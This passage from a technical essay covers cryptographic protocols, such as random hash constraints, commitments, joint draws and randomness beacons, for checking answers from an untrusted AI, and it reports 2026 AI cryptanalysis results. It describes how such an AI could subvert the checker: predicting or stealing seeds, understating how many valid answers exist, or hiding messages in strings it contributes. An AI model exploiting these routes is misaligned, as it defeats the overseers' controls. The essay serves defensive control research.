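The answerer still has some influence because it chooses which 512 of the roughly 1,024 answers to list. It can double the harmful share by leaving out harmless answers. A protocol with a fixed number of rounds cannot remove such distortion entirely. *A Protocol for Generating Random Elements with their Probabilities* (Holenstein and Künzler, 2013) cites a 1987 proof that no such protocol can select a perfectly uniform member of a set with an untrusted prover's help.

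### Public and private coins

Complexity theorists have asked whether a verifier gains anything by hiding its random choices from the prover. In a private-coin proof, the verifier may keep its coin tosses secret and send messages that reveal only part of them. In a public-coin proof, the verifier reveals each toss immediately, so the prover knows all past tosses but no future ones. The sum-check protocol is a public-coin proof because the verifier sends the prover each random number it picks.

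Fortnow's *The Complexity of Perfect Zero-Knowledge* describes a private-coin proof that two networks are different, meaning that no relabelling of the points turns one into the other. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the networks, shuffles its labels and sends the result to the prover, which must name the network it came from. If the networks are different, a powerful prover can always do this. If they are the same, the shuffled copy could have come from either, so the prover is right half the time and passes twenty rounds about once in a million attempts. A prover that saw the coin could always answer correctly, even if the networks were the same, so its answers would not show that they are different.

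Shafi Goldwasser and Michael Sipser proved in *Private Coins versus Public Coins in Interactive Proof Systems* (1986) that public coins can always replace private ones, even here, where hiding the coin seems essential, with at most two extra rounds. Sudan and Glasser (2007) explain the conversion in *Lecture 15*. Instead of answering a question about hidden coins, the prover names a question the verifier might have asked and an answer to it. The prover then shows that many sequences of coin tosses would have led the verifier to ask that question and accept that answer. This requires proving that a set is large, which the prover can do with public coins.

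The conversion requires the honest prover to find coin sequences that hash to a random target, which can be far harder than answering the original question. *On Prover-Efficient Public-Coin Emulation of Interactive Proofs* (Arnon and Rothblum, 2021) reports that the conversion increases the honest prover's running time by more than any polynomial factor, and that a straightforward version takes exponential time. Salil Vadhan showed in 2000 that, if one-way functions exist, no general conversion that treats the original protocol as a black box can avoid this slowdown. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of cryptography depends on them. Arnon and Rothblum extended Vadhan's result to proofs in which the honest prover needs only polynomial time. They also showed that the assumption is nearly necessary, because without one-way functions, proofs with a small enough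 error could be converted efficiently. Even if one-way functions exist, the conversion is efficient when the verifier tosses only about as many coins as the logarithm of the input's length, because the prover can try every possible sequence.

Secret coins can therefore save an honest answerer a lot of work, but a checker can in principle do without them. In *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?*, Fischer assumed that the AI could not access the verifier's random bits. He thought this was safe for his purpose and set public randomness aside. The assumption was unnecessary because, as Arnon and Rothblum note, the standard proof system for PSPACE uses only public coins. His scheme would still work if the AI could read each random number once the verifier had used it, but not if the AI could predict the next one.

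### Proving that there are many valid answers

A checker needs a rough idea of the number of valid answers before it can choose k, and the answerer may be the only one who knows. UIC's *Set Lower Bound IP* (2025), lecture notes from the University of Illinois Chicago, set out the Goldwasser–Sipser protocol for showing that a set S is large:

1. The verifier draws a hash function h with k output bits from a pairwise independent family, draws a random target y, and sends both to the prover.
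2. The prover looks for a member x of S with h(x) = y, and sends it with evidence that it belongs to S.
3. The verifier checks the hash and the evidence.

This is the random constraint of the earlier sections with y in place of zero. Let p = |S|/2ᵏ, and suppose p ≤ 1. The probability that some member of S hits the target is at most p, and it is at least p − p²/2 because few pairs of members both hit the target.

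Suppose the answerer claims there are at least 2²⁰ valid answers, and k = 21. If the claim is true, an answerer that can find them succeeds in each round with probability at least 3/8. If there are at most 2¹⁹, no answerer can succeed with probability above 1/4. About 300 rounds, each with a new hash function, are enough to tell the two cases apart with an error of roughly 1%. Seeing h and y does not help a cheating answerer, because it still has to produce a valid answer that h maps to y.

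The answerer can't overstate the number of valid answers, but it can understate it by failing to produce some of them, and this is the more dangerous lie. Suppose it persuades the checker that there are only 2¹⁵ valid answers. The checker then sets k = 16, expecting half an answer to survive on average, but the actual average is 16. This leaves the answerer with 4 bits of residual influence and raises the bound on the chance that a harmful answer survives from 1/2,048 to 1/64.

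### Proving that there are few

To catch this lie, the checker needs a proof that a set is small. Fortnow's protocol provides one, but the verifier must already have a random set member s that the prover does not know. The verifier picks a random linear hash function f and sends f and f(s), and the prover must reply with s. If the set is small, s is probably the only member with that hash value, so a powerful prover can find it. If the set is large, many members share the value, and the prover has to guess which one is s.

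Suppose the answerer claims there are 2¹⁵ valid answers, and the hash has 18 bits. If the claim is true, the probability that another valid answer has the same hash value as the secret one is at most 1/8, so the answerer can identify the secret answer at least 7/8 of the time. If there are actually 2²⁰ valid answers, about four others share the hash value on average, and under fully independent hashing the answerer guesses correctly only about a quarter of the time. A few dozen rounds, each with a new secret answer, would show that the claim is false.

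Here s must stay secret, because an answerer that knew it could send it back. But a checker seldom has such an s, because a random valid answer that the AI did not choose is what the checker is trying to obtain. The checker could write a question around a solution it already has, but that solution would not be a random member of the set, and the answerer might recognise it as the one a person would have written. In Fortnow's application, a simulator supplies the random member. Holenstein and Künzler mention a protocol for proving both upper and lower bounds that instead assumes the verifier already has approximate statistics about the set's size.

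The checker therefore has no general way to catch an answerer that understates the number of valid answers, so it needs an estimate from another source. When the checker is unsure, a k that is too large is safer than one that is too small, though it produces more empty draws.

### Reusing a secret constraint

When a checker filters long lists of answers with a secret hash function, the accepted answers gradually reveal the function, even if the checker reports only which answers passed. Reusing the function for the next question is therefore risky.

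With h(x) = Ax + b, an answer x passes if Ax = b modulo 2. Take any three accepted answers and combine them with XOR, which adds them bit by bit modulo 2:

A(x₁ ⊕ x₂ ⊕ x₃) = Ax₁ + Ax₂ + Ax₃ = b + b + b = b.

The combination satisfies the same constraint, and so does the XOR of any odd number of accepted answers. Twenty-one suitably independent accepted answers give 2²⁰ strings that are certain to pass.

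A lemma of Fortnow's states that linearly independent strings have independent, uniformly random hash values under a random linear hash function. Fortnow's functions have no b, but appending a 1 to every answer turns b into one more column of A, so the lemma applies here too. The leak therefore extends only to XORs of an odd number of accepted answers. Any other string still passes with probability 2⁻²¹, however many accepted answers someone has collected.

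The constraint consists of k equations in n bits. If none of the equations is redundant, n − k + 1 suitably independent accepted answers reveal the constraint completely. For n = 1,000 and k = 21, that is 980 answers. If all answers follow a template and differ in only 100 bits, 80 are enough.

The XOR of three proofs is almost always gibberish, so this matters less for proofs than for answers that can be nearly any string, such as numerical settings or raw data. For those answers, whoever writes the next question can build it around a string that is certain to pass, just as with a seed published in January. A cryptographic hash has no such XOR pattern, but an answer that passed once will pass again under the same seed. Using a new seed for each question fixes both problems.

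### Weak generators and other leaks

The answerer might also work out a seed before the checker draws it. Software that starts its random number generator from a 32-bit number can produce only about 4.3 billion different sequences. Anyone who sees the first seed the software publishes can try every sequence within hours on an ordinary computer, find the one that matches, and compute every later seed. Starting from a 256-bit number makes this search infeasible.

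Some generators are predictable no matter how long their starting value is. Python's standard random module uses the Mersenne Twister, which produces 32 bits at a time. *Software Platform for Hybrid Pseudo-Random Sequence Generation and Predictability Analysis* (2026) explains that each output can be calculated from those 624, 623 and 227 places earlier. A seed of 21,021 bits for A and b takes 657 outputs, so anyone who saw one published seed could predict all later seeds. *One RNG to Rule Them All* (2026) points out that insecure generators can pass the same statistical tests as secure ones, and lists attacks in which poor seeding, or too little randomness while a machine was starting up, exposed private keys.

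Neural networks can learn to predict some generators from their outputs alone. *Software Platform for Hybrid Pseudo-Random Sequence Generation and Predictability Analysis* discusses a network that did this for the Mersenne Twister, but the network had only learned the known formula, so it brought no advantage. *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?* (2025) trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, on linear congruential generators. These generators multiply the last number by a constant a, add a constant c and keep the remainder after division by m. The transformers predicted sequences with values of a and c that they had never seen, for m up to 2³².

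Tao and Barkeshli (2025), in *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, then tried permuted congruential generators, which scramble the internal number before they output it. Models trained on one variant with 16 bits of internal state almost always predicted the next output correctly after seeing 128 outputs. On a simpler generator that reveals one bit at a time, a model reached 95% accuracy by the 256th output. The models weren't told m or a, which published attacks on permuted generators assume the attacker knows. The models needed about ½√m outputs to exceed 90% accuracy, or roughly a thousand for m = 2²², the largest case. The default generator in NumPy, a widely used Python library, belongs to this family and has m = 2¹²⁸. If the trend continued, a model would need about 2⁶³ outputs to predict it, so this method does not threaten it. A checker still shouldn't use it for seeds,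 because it wasn't designed to withstand an adversary and its m and a are public.

Operating systems provide cryptographic generators, which are much stronger. These typically rely on ciphers such as ChaCha or AES, which scramble data over many rounds. The best attacks that Fluri and colleagues list reach 7 of AES's 10 rounds, in about 2⁹⁹ steps, and 7 of ChaCha's 20, in about 2¹⁴⁸. AI models are getting better at such attacks. The five that Fluri and colleagues tested broke between 65% and 86% of 49 schemes with known practical weaknesses, and two of them independently found a new attack that recovers the full key of SpoC, a former candidate for a US standard. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview made the best attack of its type on 7-round AES 200 to 800 times faster, for about $100,000. That attack is still completely impractical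 and does not work on the full cipher. The lattice results covered in Martin's *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (1 December 2026) concern public-key standards, which these generators do not use.

A checker worried about future attacks can toss a coin 256 times after the freeze and expand the result with a cryptographic hash. Because the seed then comes from coin tosses, no generator's earlier outputs could reveal it.

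The machine that holds the seed is probably a weaker point than the cipher. Anthropic also found that Mythos Preview could exploit flaws in several major cryptographic libraries, and those flaws were programming errors, not mathematical ones. An answerer that can run code on the checker's network might read a stored seed from a file, a log or a program's memory. If the checker draws the seed after the freeze and publishes it at once, no seed exists to steal before the freeze. An answerer with access to the machine could still tamper with the draw, so the draw should take place on a machine the answerer cannot reach.

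## Letting the checker draw: manipulation, commitments and joint draws

If the checker draws the seed after the freeze, on a machine the answerer cannot reach, neither the asker nor the answerer knows the seed in advance. But the checker may also care which answer comes out. For example, a checker at a software company might prefer a program that needs the company's own product, and can keep drawing seeds until it gets one.

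### A checker with a favourite answer

The checker can put the same question to the answerer under many seeds and publish only the seed whose answer it likes best. Suppose it likes one valid answer in ten. In the running example, with k = 21, a survivor exists in 39% of draws, so about 3.9% of draws produce an answer the checker likes. By the grinding formula, the chance that at least one of G draws does so is

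1 − (1 − 0.039)ᴳ,

which is 33% for ten draws and 98% for a hundred. An honest checker who keeps the first answer that arrives gets one it likes 10% of the time.

Once the checker has collected a few dozen valid answers, it can pick the one it prefers and try seeds on its own computer until that answer hashes to zero. This takes a few seconds, and the checker doesn't need to query the answerer for each seed.

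A checker who has to keep the first seed can still change the constraint derived from it by changing k, as described earlier, or the hash function. It might use SHA-256 or SHA-3, put the seed before or after the answer, take the first 21 bits or the last 21, require all zeros or all ones, read the bytes in either order, and hash the answer compressed or uncompressed. Each choice is easy to defend, but together these six choices allow 64 different constraints from one honestly drawn seed, and the chance that at least one of them yields an answer the checker likes is about 92%.

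### Suspect constants

Cryptographers have met this problem in published standards, which often contain numbers that are supposed to be arbitrary. The best-known case is Dual EC, a random number generator that the US standards institute NIST adopted in 2006. It uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, whose points can be added together. Multiplying a point by a number is easy, but recovering the number from the result is supposed to be infeasible. At each step the generator uses P and its current internal number to compute a new internal number, s, and then outputs most of the first coordinate of sQ.

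In 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed out that anyone who knew a number d with P = dQ could predict all of the generator's later output. They would recover the point sQ by trying the 65,536 possibilities for the 16 bits that the generator leaves out, then multiply it by d to get sP, which determines the next internal number. Anyone who picks d first and computes P from Q can do this, and nobody else can tell from the points that they chose them this way. The standard didn't explain where its points came from. NIST dropped the generator after press reports in 2013, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, indicated that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had planted the weakness. In 2015 the network company Juniper disclosed unauthorised code in its firewalls, and researchers found that someone had replaced the firewalls' Q with another point three years earlier.

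Taking constants from a source that looks innocent, such as the digits of π, is a common defence, but Daniel Bernstein, Tanja Lange and colleagues showed in 2014 that it proves little. They imagined a saboteur who knows a secret weakness that affects one elliptic curve in a million and wants a standard to adopt such a curve. The saboteur can vary the mathematical constant, the hash function, how digits become bits and many other details, then publish only the combination that produced a weak curve, with a plausible reason for each choice. Using procedures that looked respectable, the researchers produced curves whose coefficients contained the hexadecimal string BADA55.

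A checker who takes the seed from the digits of π has the same freedom, and the asker would have foreknowledge as well.

### Committing to a seed

A commitment lets the checker fix a seed without revealing it. The simplest kind uses SHA-256:

1. The checker draws a random 256-bit seed s and a random string r, called a nonce. It publishes c, the SHA-256 hash of s and r together.
2. The asker freezes the question, and the checker publishes the digest of the six frozen items.
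3. The checker opens the commitment by publishing s and r.
4. Anyone can hash s and r, compare the result with c, and derive the constraint from s.

The nonce matters when the secret is easy to guess. Someone who publishes only the hash of a die roll has revealed the roll, because anyone can hash all six possibilities.

A commitment scheme must be hiding and binding. Let Com(s, r) be the value published for seed s and nonce r. The scheme is hiding if an adversary who chooses any two seeds, and then sees a commitment to one of them picked at random, can guess which one with probability at most 1/2 + ε, for a tiny ε such as 2⁻¹²⁸. It is binding if anyone trying to find two pairs (s, r) and (s′, r′) with different seeds and Com(s, r) = Com(s′, r′) has a similarly tiny probability of success. Such pairs would let the checker open the same commitment as either seed.

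No scheme of this kind has both properties against an adversary with unlimited computing power, who can try every seed and nonce. If c fits only one seed, this search reveals it, and if c fits many, the search finds a second opening. At least one of the properties therefore depends on a computation being too hard for the adversary.

The checker could also cheat by publishing many commitments in different places and later opening the most convenient one. To prevent this, all commitments should go into one public log, and each should include the number of its question.

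Even then, the checker knows the seed while the asker is still writing the question. If the checker can suggest wordings, it can test them against the seed, as an asker could with a seed published in January. It could also pass the seed to the asker. When the same organisation asks and checks, the commitment gives very little protection. The organisation can finish the question privately, collect valid answers, search for a seed that favours the answer it prefers, publish the commitment, and then announce the question. The auditor can see that the commitment came before the announcement, but cannot tell when the organisation wrote the question.

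The checker and the asker therefore have to be separate people who do not share drafts, or someone else has to contribute to the seed. The second remedy is easier to audit because, unlike separation, it leaves a public record.

### Two parties draw together

In 1981 Manuel Blum described how two people who do not trust each other, such as a divorced couple deciding who gets the car, can toss a coin by telephone. Blum's method used number theory, but any commitment scheme works. Alice commits to a random bit, Bob announces his own random bit, and Alice then opens her commitment. The result of the toss is the XOR of the two bits.

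For a 256-bit seed, the parties do the same with strings:

1. One party draws a random string u and publishes a commitment to it.
2. The asker freezes the question.
3. The other party draws a random string v and publishes it openly.
4. The first party opens u.
5. The seed is u ⊕ v.

If u is uniformly random and independent of v, then for any particular seed z

Pr[u ⊕ v = z] = Σ Pr[v = w] · Pr[u = z ⊕ w] = Σ Pr[v = w] · 2⁻²⁵⁶ = 2⁻²⁵⁶,

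where the sums run over all values w that v can take. It makes no difference how the second party chose v. By the same calculation, an honest v makes the seed uniform however badly the first party chose u. One honest party is enough, and neither knows the seed before the freeze unless they collude.

The calculation requires u and v to be independent, and the commitment ensures this. The second party cannot fit v to u because the commitment hides u, and the first party cannot change u after seeing v because the commitment is binding. Without a commitment, whoever speaks last can set the seed to any value z by sending z ⊕ u.

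Independence can also fail if both parties commit before either opens. The second party can copy the first party's commitment without knowing what string it hides, wait for the opening and copy that too. The two strings are then equal, so the seed is all zeros, as the copier knew it would be. If the commitments are SHA-256 hashes, including each party's name in its commitment and rejecting duplicates prevents this. Rejecting duplicates is not enough for some algebraic schemes, which let a copier turn a commitment to u into a commitment to a related value. This cannot happen in the five steps above, because the second party never commits.

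### Refusing to open

The first party learns the seed as soon as v appears, before anyone else. If it dislikes the result, it can refuse to open u and claim to have lost the file. If the others then hold a new draw, the first party gets a second chance. An outcome with probability p per draw has probability 1 − (1 − p)² of occurring at least once in two draws. For a fair coin, this raises the chance of getting the favoured side from 1/2 to 3/4. In the running example, the bound on the chance of a harmful survivor rises from 1/2,048 to about 1/1,024. Each further refusal adds another draw to the grinding formula.

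Richard Cleve proved in 1986 that two parties cannot eliminate this bias by exchanging more messages. In any coin-tossing protocol with r rounds in which an honest party always gets a result, even if the other side stops responding, one of the two can bias the result by at least a constant times 1/r. Tal Moran, Moni Naor and Gil Segev showed in 2009 that protocols with a bias of about this size exist, under standard assumptions. A bias below one in a thousand would take something like a thousand rounds.

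Cleve's bound applies only if the honest party must always end up with a result. A checker can instead let the question lapse and publicly record who refused to open. The refusing party can then veto the question but can't get a second draw. If the question is too important to lapse, the first party can split u and its nonce among five trustees so that any three can reconstruct them. Refusing to open then achieves nothing, although three dishonest trustees could learn u early. Whoever reveals last is also a problem for public beacons that combine many contributions.

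The party that commits sees the seed first and can block it. If the checker commits and an auditor supplies v, the checker has this veto. If the auditor commits and the checker supplies v, the checker must publish v before it knows anything about the seed, so it has nothing to gain by stopping. The auditor should usually commit, because it has less interest in which answer comes out.

### Choosing the second party

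An auditor who contributes to the draw has direct evidence that the draw was fair, because it knows that it tossed its own coins honestly. But an outsider who reads the record later sees only two random-looking strings and has to trust that at least one party was honest.

A rival of the checker is more convincing to such an outsider. If two competing AI companies, or institutes from two countries that distrust each other, each supply a string, they would have to conspire to rig the seed. A rival may want to cause trouble, so it should supply v. In that role it can refuse to take part, but it has to decide before it can learn the seed.

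An untrusted AI answerer should not contribute to the seed. Including it would give a role to the party that a rigged draw constrains, and the XOR would be uniform as long as the checker is honest and its commitment hides u. But the people who will use the answer need protection most, and they would get none if the checker and the answerer had a common interest. The answerer could also use its string v to send a message. Nothing forces an AI to pick v at random, and the auditor needs v to recompute the seed, so the procedure would publish 256 bits of the AI's own choosing. By comparison, the answerer in the running example has only 20 bits of residual influence before the checker adds any constraint.

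### Which property has to be unconditional

Every commitment depends on a hard computation for either hiding or binding. The property that doesn't depend on one should be the one that the party with more computing power or mathematical skill would attack. When people commit to a seed that a powerful AI must not learn, the AI would attack the hiding, while the people might attack the binding. Hiding should therefore hold against unlimited computation, as it does in Torben Pedersen's 1991 scheme.

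Pedersen commitments use a set of numbers in which multiplying is easy and finding an exponent is hard, and two fixed elements g and h. The commitment to a seed s with nonce r is C = gˢ · hʳ. As a toy example, take g = 2 and h = 3, multiply modulo 23 and count exponents modulo 11. Seed 4 with nonce 6 gives 16 · 16 = 256, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 23. Seed 7 with nonce 7 gives 13 · 2 = 26, which also leaves 3. Each of the eleven possible seeds has exactly one nonce that leads to 3, so the published 3 carries no information about the seed, even for an AI with unlimited computing power.

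The commitment binds the checker only if the checker doesn't know which power of g equals h. In the example, h = g⁸, since 2⁸ = 256 leaves a remainder of 3. Anyone who knows the exponent 8 can compute a matching nonce for any seed, and anyone who finds two openings can work out the exponent from them. Finding the exponent from g and h alone is the discrete logarithm problem, which is thought to be impractical to solve when the numbers are hundreds of digits long. But a checker who picked the exponent first and computed h from it could open its commitments however it liked, just as whoever chose the Dual EC points could predict the generator's output. So the checker should either derive h by hashing a public text, with the auditor fixing the text and the method, or let the auditor supply h.

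If an AI makes the commitment, it is the party that might cheat on the binding. This could happen if an answerer had to commit to a list of answers that it could not yet reveal. Naor's scheme, published in 1991, then fits better. It uses a generator G that stretches 128 random bits into 384 bits that look random:

1. The checker sends a random 384-bit string R.
2. To commit to the bit 0, the AI picks a random 128-bit string z and sends G(z). To commit to 1, it sends G(z) ⊕ R.
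3. To open, it reveals z and the bit.

The AI can cheat only if two strings z and z′ exist with G(z) ⊕ G(z′) = R. There are 2²⁵⁶ pairs of strings and 2³⁸⁴ possible values of R, so such a pair exists for at most a fraction 2⁻¹²⁸ of those values. For any other R, the AI cannot cheat, however intelligent it is. The recipients of the commitment could in principle discover the bit by trying every z, but that could take up to 2¹²⁸ attempts. Committing to 256 bits this way takes about 12 kilobytes.

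### AI attacks on cryptography in 2026

How much these distinctions matter depends on how good AI becomes at breaking the computational half. Along with the faster attack on seven-round AES, Anthropic's July results included an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme that had survived two years of expert review and was then in the third round of a NIST competition. In about 60 hours, Claude Mythos Preview found a symmetry in the lattice (a regular grid of points) on which HAWK's security rests. Earlier work had proved that such a symmetry would permit an attack, but not that anyone could find one. Recovering a key for the smallest version, HAWK-256, now takes 2³⁸ steps instead of 2⁶⁴, which is practical. *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* (Aumasson, 2026) puts the new security level of HAWK-512 at no more than 108 bits instead of the intended 128. HAWK's designers confirmed the attack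 and withdrew the scheme, according to *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026).

Earlier attacks like the AES one had to try 256 values at one stage and look each up in a large table. The model devised a fingerprint that is the same for all 256, so the attacker no longer has to guess the value, but the fingerprint takes longer to compute. The attacker still needs the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages. Two researchers took nearly a month to convince themselves that the method was correct. The cryptographer Matthew Green, in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), judged the two results "very different in quality".

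Mythos Preview did not break full AES or the full version of any other cipher that Anthropic reported on. Its practical attacks reached 13 of the 24 rounds of the cipher LEA and 6 of the 32 rounds of Serpent. It improved known attacks on the hash functions SHA-1 and Poseidon by less than a factor of ten. Anthropic listed no attack on SHA-256, the function used in the simple commitment above. That is only moderately reassuring, because the model's failures partly reflected how hard it searched. It first reported that AES had "nothing easy to find" and found its attack only after a researcher repeatedly told it to look for something new.

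Aumasson, who helped design the hash function BLAKE3, was confident that language models would not break any established scheme. His reasons mostly concern ciphers and hash functions, whose designers remove any mathematical structure an attacker could reason about and repeat the same messy operations for many rounds. Nearly all known attacks rely on statistical patterns in how differences in the input affect the output, and people have searched for such patterns for decades. He made an exception for hash functions with an algebraic structure, such as Poseidon, so a cautious checker should avoid them.

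On 25 November the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that new algorithms would break cryptography in current use, and that he was "virtually certain, from multiple reliable sources" that AI companies were holding back major results. America 2.0's *Has RSA encryption been broken?* (2026) records that he narrowed this two days later, saying that the only breakthrough he had specific information about was theoretical and posed no imminent danger to deployed systems. Anthropic's lattice results, published on 30 November, fit that description. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers who saw the work in advance, found that the new attack needs a quantum computer and vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks on NIST's standards.

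Aaronson's first warning then proved closer to the truth. On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers, and are not an immediate threat to the public. Both companies are withholding the methods. Aumasson's confidence in all established schemes now looks misplaced, but nothing public contradicts his argument about ciphers and hash functions.

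We can still only infer which schemes are weak. On 2 December, the NSA urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography. Its list of algorithms to look out for, quoted in Garrett (2026), *What do we do with keys?*, includes the smaller elliptic curves. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concludes that 256-bit elliptic curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the agency's earlier guidance already preferred the larger curves. A remark by Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, is probably better evidence than the wording of the list. Prince had been briefed on the discovery and told people to assume it concerned anything that uses RSA or elliptic curves (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*).

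### Commitments after the December disclosures

Pedersen commitments usually use elliptic curves of exactly this size. If someone can compute discrete logarithms on them, the binding fails completely, but the hiding is unaffected because it rests on a counting argument rather than a hard problem. A checker could compute the secret exponent behind h just once, perhaps months in advance, and then open any commitment to any seed within moments, so a short deadline for the opening would not help.

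AI companies are the organisations most likely to have such a method, and they may also be checking answers from their own models. Because the methods are secret, an outside auditor cannot tell what a particular checker can break.

A construction that Shai Halevi and Silvio Micali published in 1996 avoids discrete logarithms and still hides the seed s from an adversary with unlimited computing power. It uses the same function, Ax + b, as the hash constraint. The checker draws a random 768-bit string x and a random grid A of 256 rows, and sets b = s + Ax modulo 2. It publishes A, b and the SHA-256 hash of x, about 24 kilobytes in all. To open the commitment, the checker reveals x, and anyone can compute s = Ax + b.

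The hash of x is only 256 bits long, so it leaves about 512 bits of uncertainty about x, even if SHA-256 is badly designed. That much uncertainty makes the 256 bits of Ax look random to anyone, with an error of about 2⁻¹²⁸, so b reveals practically nothing about s. To open the commitment to a different seed, the checker would need two values of x with the same SHA-256 hash. The best known general method for finding such a pair takes about 2¹²⁸ steps.

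This would probably still work even in the bad case that Green raises in a passage quoted by Willison (2026), a world theorists call "Minicrypt", where one-way functions exist but public-key cryptography does not. Naor's scheme works there because the generator it needs can be built from any one-way function. The Halevi–Micali scheme needs somewhat more, a hash function for which nobody can find two inputs with the same output.

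CIRG recommends combining encryption schemes with different mathematical foundations. Commitments can also be combined, but the method must suit the threat. If the checker publishes two commitments to the same seed, one Pedersen and one Halevi–Micali, it must break the binding of both to change the seed. The seed stays hidden only if both schemes hide it, which these two do against any amount of computation. If either scheme might leak, the checker would instead write the seed as s = s₁ ⊕ s₂, with s₁ random, and commit to each part under a different scheme. An AI would then have to break the hiding of both schemes to learn s, but a checker could change the seed by breaking the binding of either one.

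## Taking the seed from a public randomness beacon

A joint draw convinces only people who trust at least one of the two parties. Others may prefer a random value that neither party helped make. A randomness beacon is a public service that issues such values on a schedule. Michael Rabin proposed the idea in 1983, and people now use beacons for lotteries, audits and blockchains.

*Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) sets three conditions that also suit a random constraint: nobody can predict a value before its scheduled time, anyone can verify it afterwards, and each round has only one possible value. *RANDGENER* (Mondal, Rooparaghunath and Gupta, 2023) adds that no participant should be able to stop the beacon or keep its output from honest users. Beacons differ mainly in whom users have to trust to meet these conditions.

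### The NIST beacon

NIST started its beacon in September 2013. It posts 512 random bits every 60 seconds, with a number, a time and a signature. Each post, or pulse, includes a hash of the previous one, so NIST cannot change an old value without detection. The project page, last updated in February 2025, still labels version 2.0 "Beta -- work in progress". NIST's *Interoperable Randomness Beacons* lists the final specification as due in 2022, but work on it was continuing in January 2025, according to a note on the draft by Kelsey, Brandão and colleagues.

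The signatures and hashes prove what NIST published, but not that the value was random. NIST acknowledges this in its 2019 draft. Corrupted beacon software could produce its numbers by encrypting a counter with a key that an outsider also holds. The outsider could then predict them, and nobody else would notice.

Corrupted software could also generate many candidate pulses and publish the one that best suits an insider. The draft estimates that a fast signing device would allow about 2²⁰ attempts a minute. In the running example, about one seed in 2,048 lets a harmful answer through, so an insider with a list of the harmful answers would succeed almost at once. An insider who wanted one particular answer to pass would have a 39% chance of succeeding within a minute. If the software ran a day ahead of schedule, it could make about a thousand times as many attempts.

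The draft's remedy is to combine two beacons. Each pulse contains a commitment to a random number that the beacon will reveal in its next pulse, and the user hashes both beacons' outputs and revealed numbers together. One honest beacon is enough to make the result unpredictable. But a dishonest operator can wait for the other beacon's number, compute the result, and fake an outage if the result is unfavorable. Under the draft, users abandon the attempt when a pulse is missing, so the dishonest operator can veto a result just as a party can by refusing to open its commitment.

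### drand and quicknet

The drand network spreads trust across many organisations, which call themselves the League of Entropy. Cloudflare's *League of Entropy* lists 18 members, including Cloudflare, the Ethereum Foundation, the Swiss university EPFL and the University of Chile. Drand's quicknet chain has issued a value every three seconds since 23 August 2023 (drand, 2023).

Each member's server holds a share of one secret signing key. In every round the servers sign the round number with their shares, and any large enough group of these partial signatures combines into a full signature. The random value is the hash of that signature. Only one valid signature exists for a given key and round number, so the value is the same whichever servers take part. Anyone can check the signature against the network's public key.

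A member who withholds a partial signature therefore cannot change the value, and if enough members did so, they could only delay it. It would be worse if a large enough group colluded, because they could compute future values. On quicknet the signed message is just the round number, so they could compute next year's values today without leaving a trace, though they still could not choose them. To benefit, they would have to influence a question before its freeze, as an asker could with a seed published in January.

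Someone who broke the elliptic curve behind quicknet's signatures could also predict its values, without any member's help. After the December disclosures about weaknesses discovered by AI, a checker should not rely on quicknet alone.

League of Entropy's *DRAND network status* showed the main network operational on 28 February 2026, with 100% uptime over 90 days. Later that year, Karamuk and colleagues tested the live quicknet by requesting 240 rounds from two public relays. The relays first served each value between a fraction of a second and 1.65 seconds after its scheduled time. Protocol Labs looked after drand for four years, then spun the team off into a company called Randamu, according to drand's *fastnet sunsetting dates are set*.

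Quicknet also supports timelock encryption, which encrypts a message so that anyone can read it once a chosen round appears. This is another way to handle a party that refuses to open its commitment in a joint draw. The party encrypts its string to a future round, and the other party publishes its own string before that round. Once the round appears, anyone can compute the seed, whether or not the first party cooperates. The rules should set a default string in advance for use if the message doesn't decrypt to a valid one.

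### CURBy

The University of Colorado's beacon, CURBy, draws its randomness from a quantum experiment. Kavuri, Palfree and colleagues (2024), in *Traceable random numbers from a nonlocal quantum advantage*, describe how three organisations share the work:

1. The university publishes the parameters for the statistical analysis before the experiment starts.
2. NIST sends pairs of entangled photons to two stations about 110 metres apart. Each station picks one of two measurements at random and records the outcome before any signal, even at the speed of light, could bring news of the other station's choice. Fifteen million such trials take about a minute. NIST passes the data to the university and publishes a hash of them.
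3. The university tests whether the data contain at least 820 bits of unpredictability. The correlations between the stations can show this without any assumption about how the photon source works inside.
4. The university publicly commits to using the next drand value, waits for it, and uses it to distil the data into 512 nearly uniform bits.

Each organisation records its steps in a chain of hashes, and the chains include one another's hashes. An organisation therefore can't rewrite its history unnoticed without also rewriting the others' chains.

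In the first 40 days the procedure succeeded in 7,434 of 7,454 runs. Most of the failures came from software errors in the equipment that records detection times. An output usually took between 3.5 and 5.5 minutes. However, the experiment runs only about 17 hours a day because its detectors need a cooling cycle, so a request made at the wrong time can take seven hours.

CURBy still requires trust. Kavuri and colleagues assume that the recording devices are secure and report the outcomes accurately, which outsiders cannot check. But if the experiment is run honestly, someone who can predict drand still cannot predict CURBy, because the photon data do not exist yet. When *Nature* published the results in 2025, NIST presented CURBy as a free public service with daily broadcasts.

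### The last-revealer attack

Some beacons combine random numbers from many people, who all commit to their numbers and then reveal them. The last person to reveal can compute the result first and withhold their number if they dislike it.

Ethereum's beacon, RANDAO, has this weakness. Ethereum divides time into epochs of 32 slots, each lasting 12 seconds, and assigns a validator to propose a block in each slot. Each proposer's block contributes a value fixed in advance, and RANDAO mixes these values together. A proposer who publishes no block loses the reward but keeps its value out of the mix. Whoever controls the last slot of an epoch can therefore choose between two results, and whoever controls the last four can choose among 2⁴ = 16.

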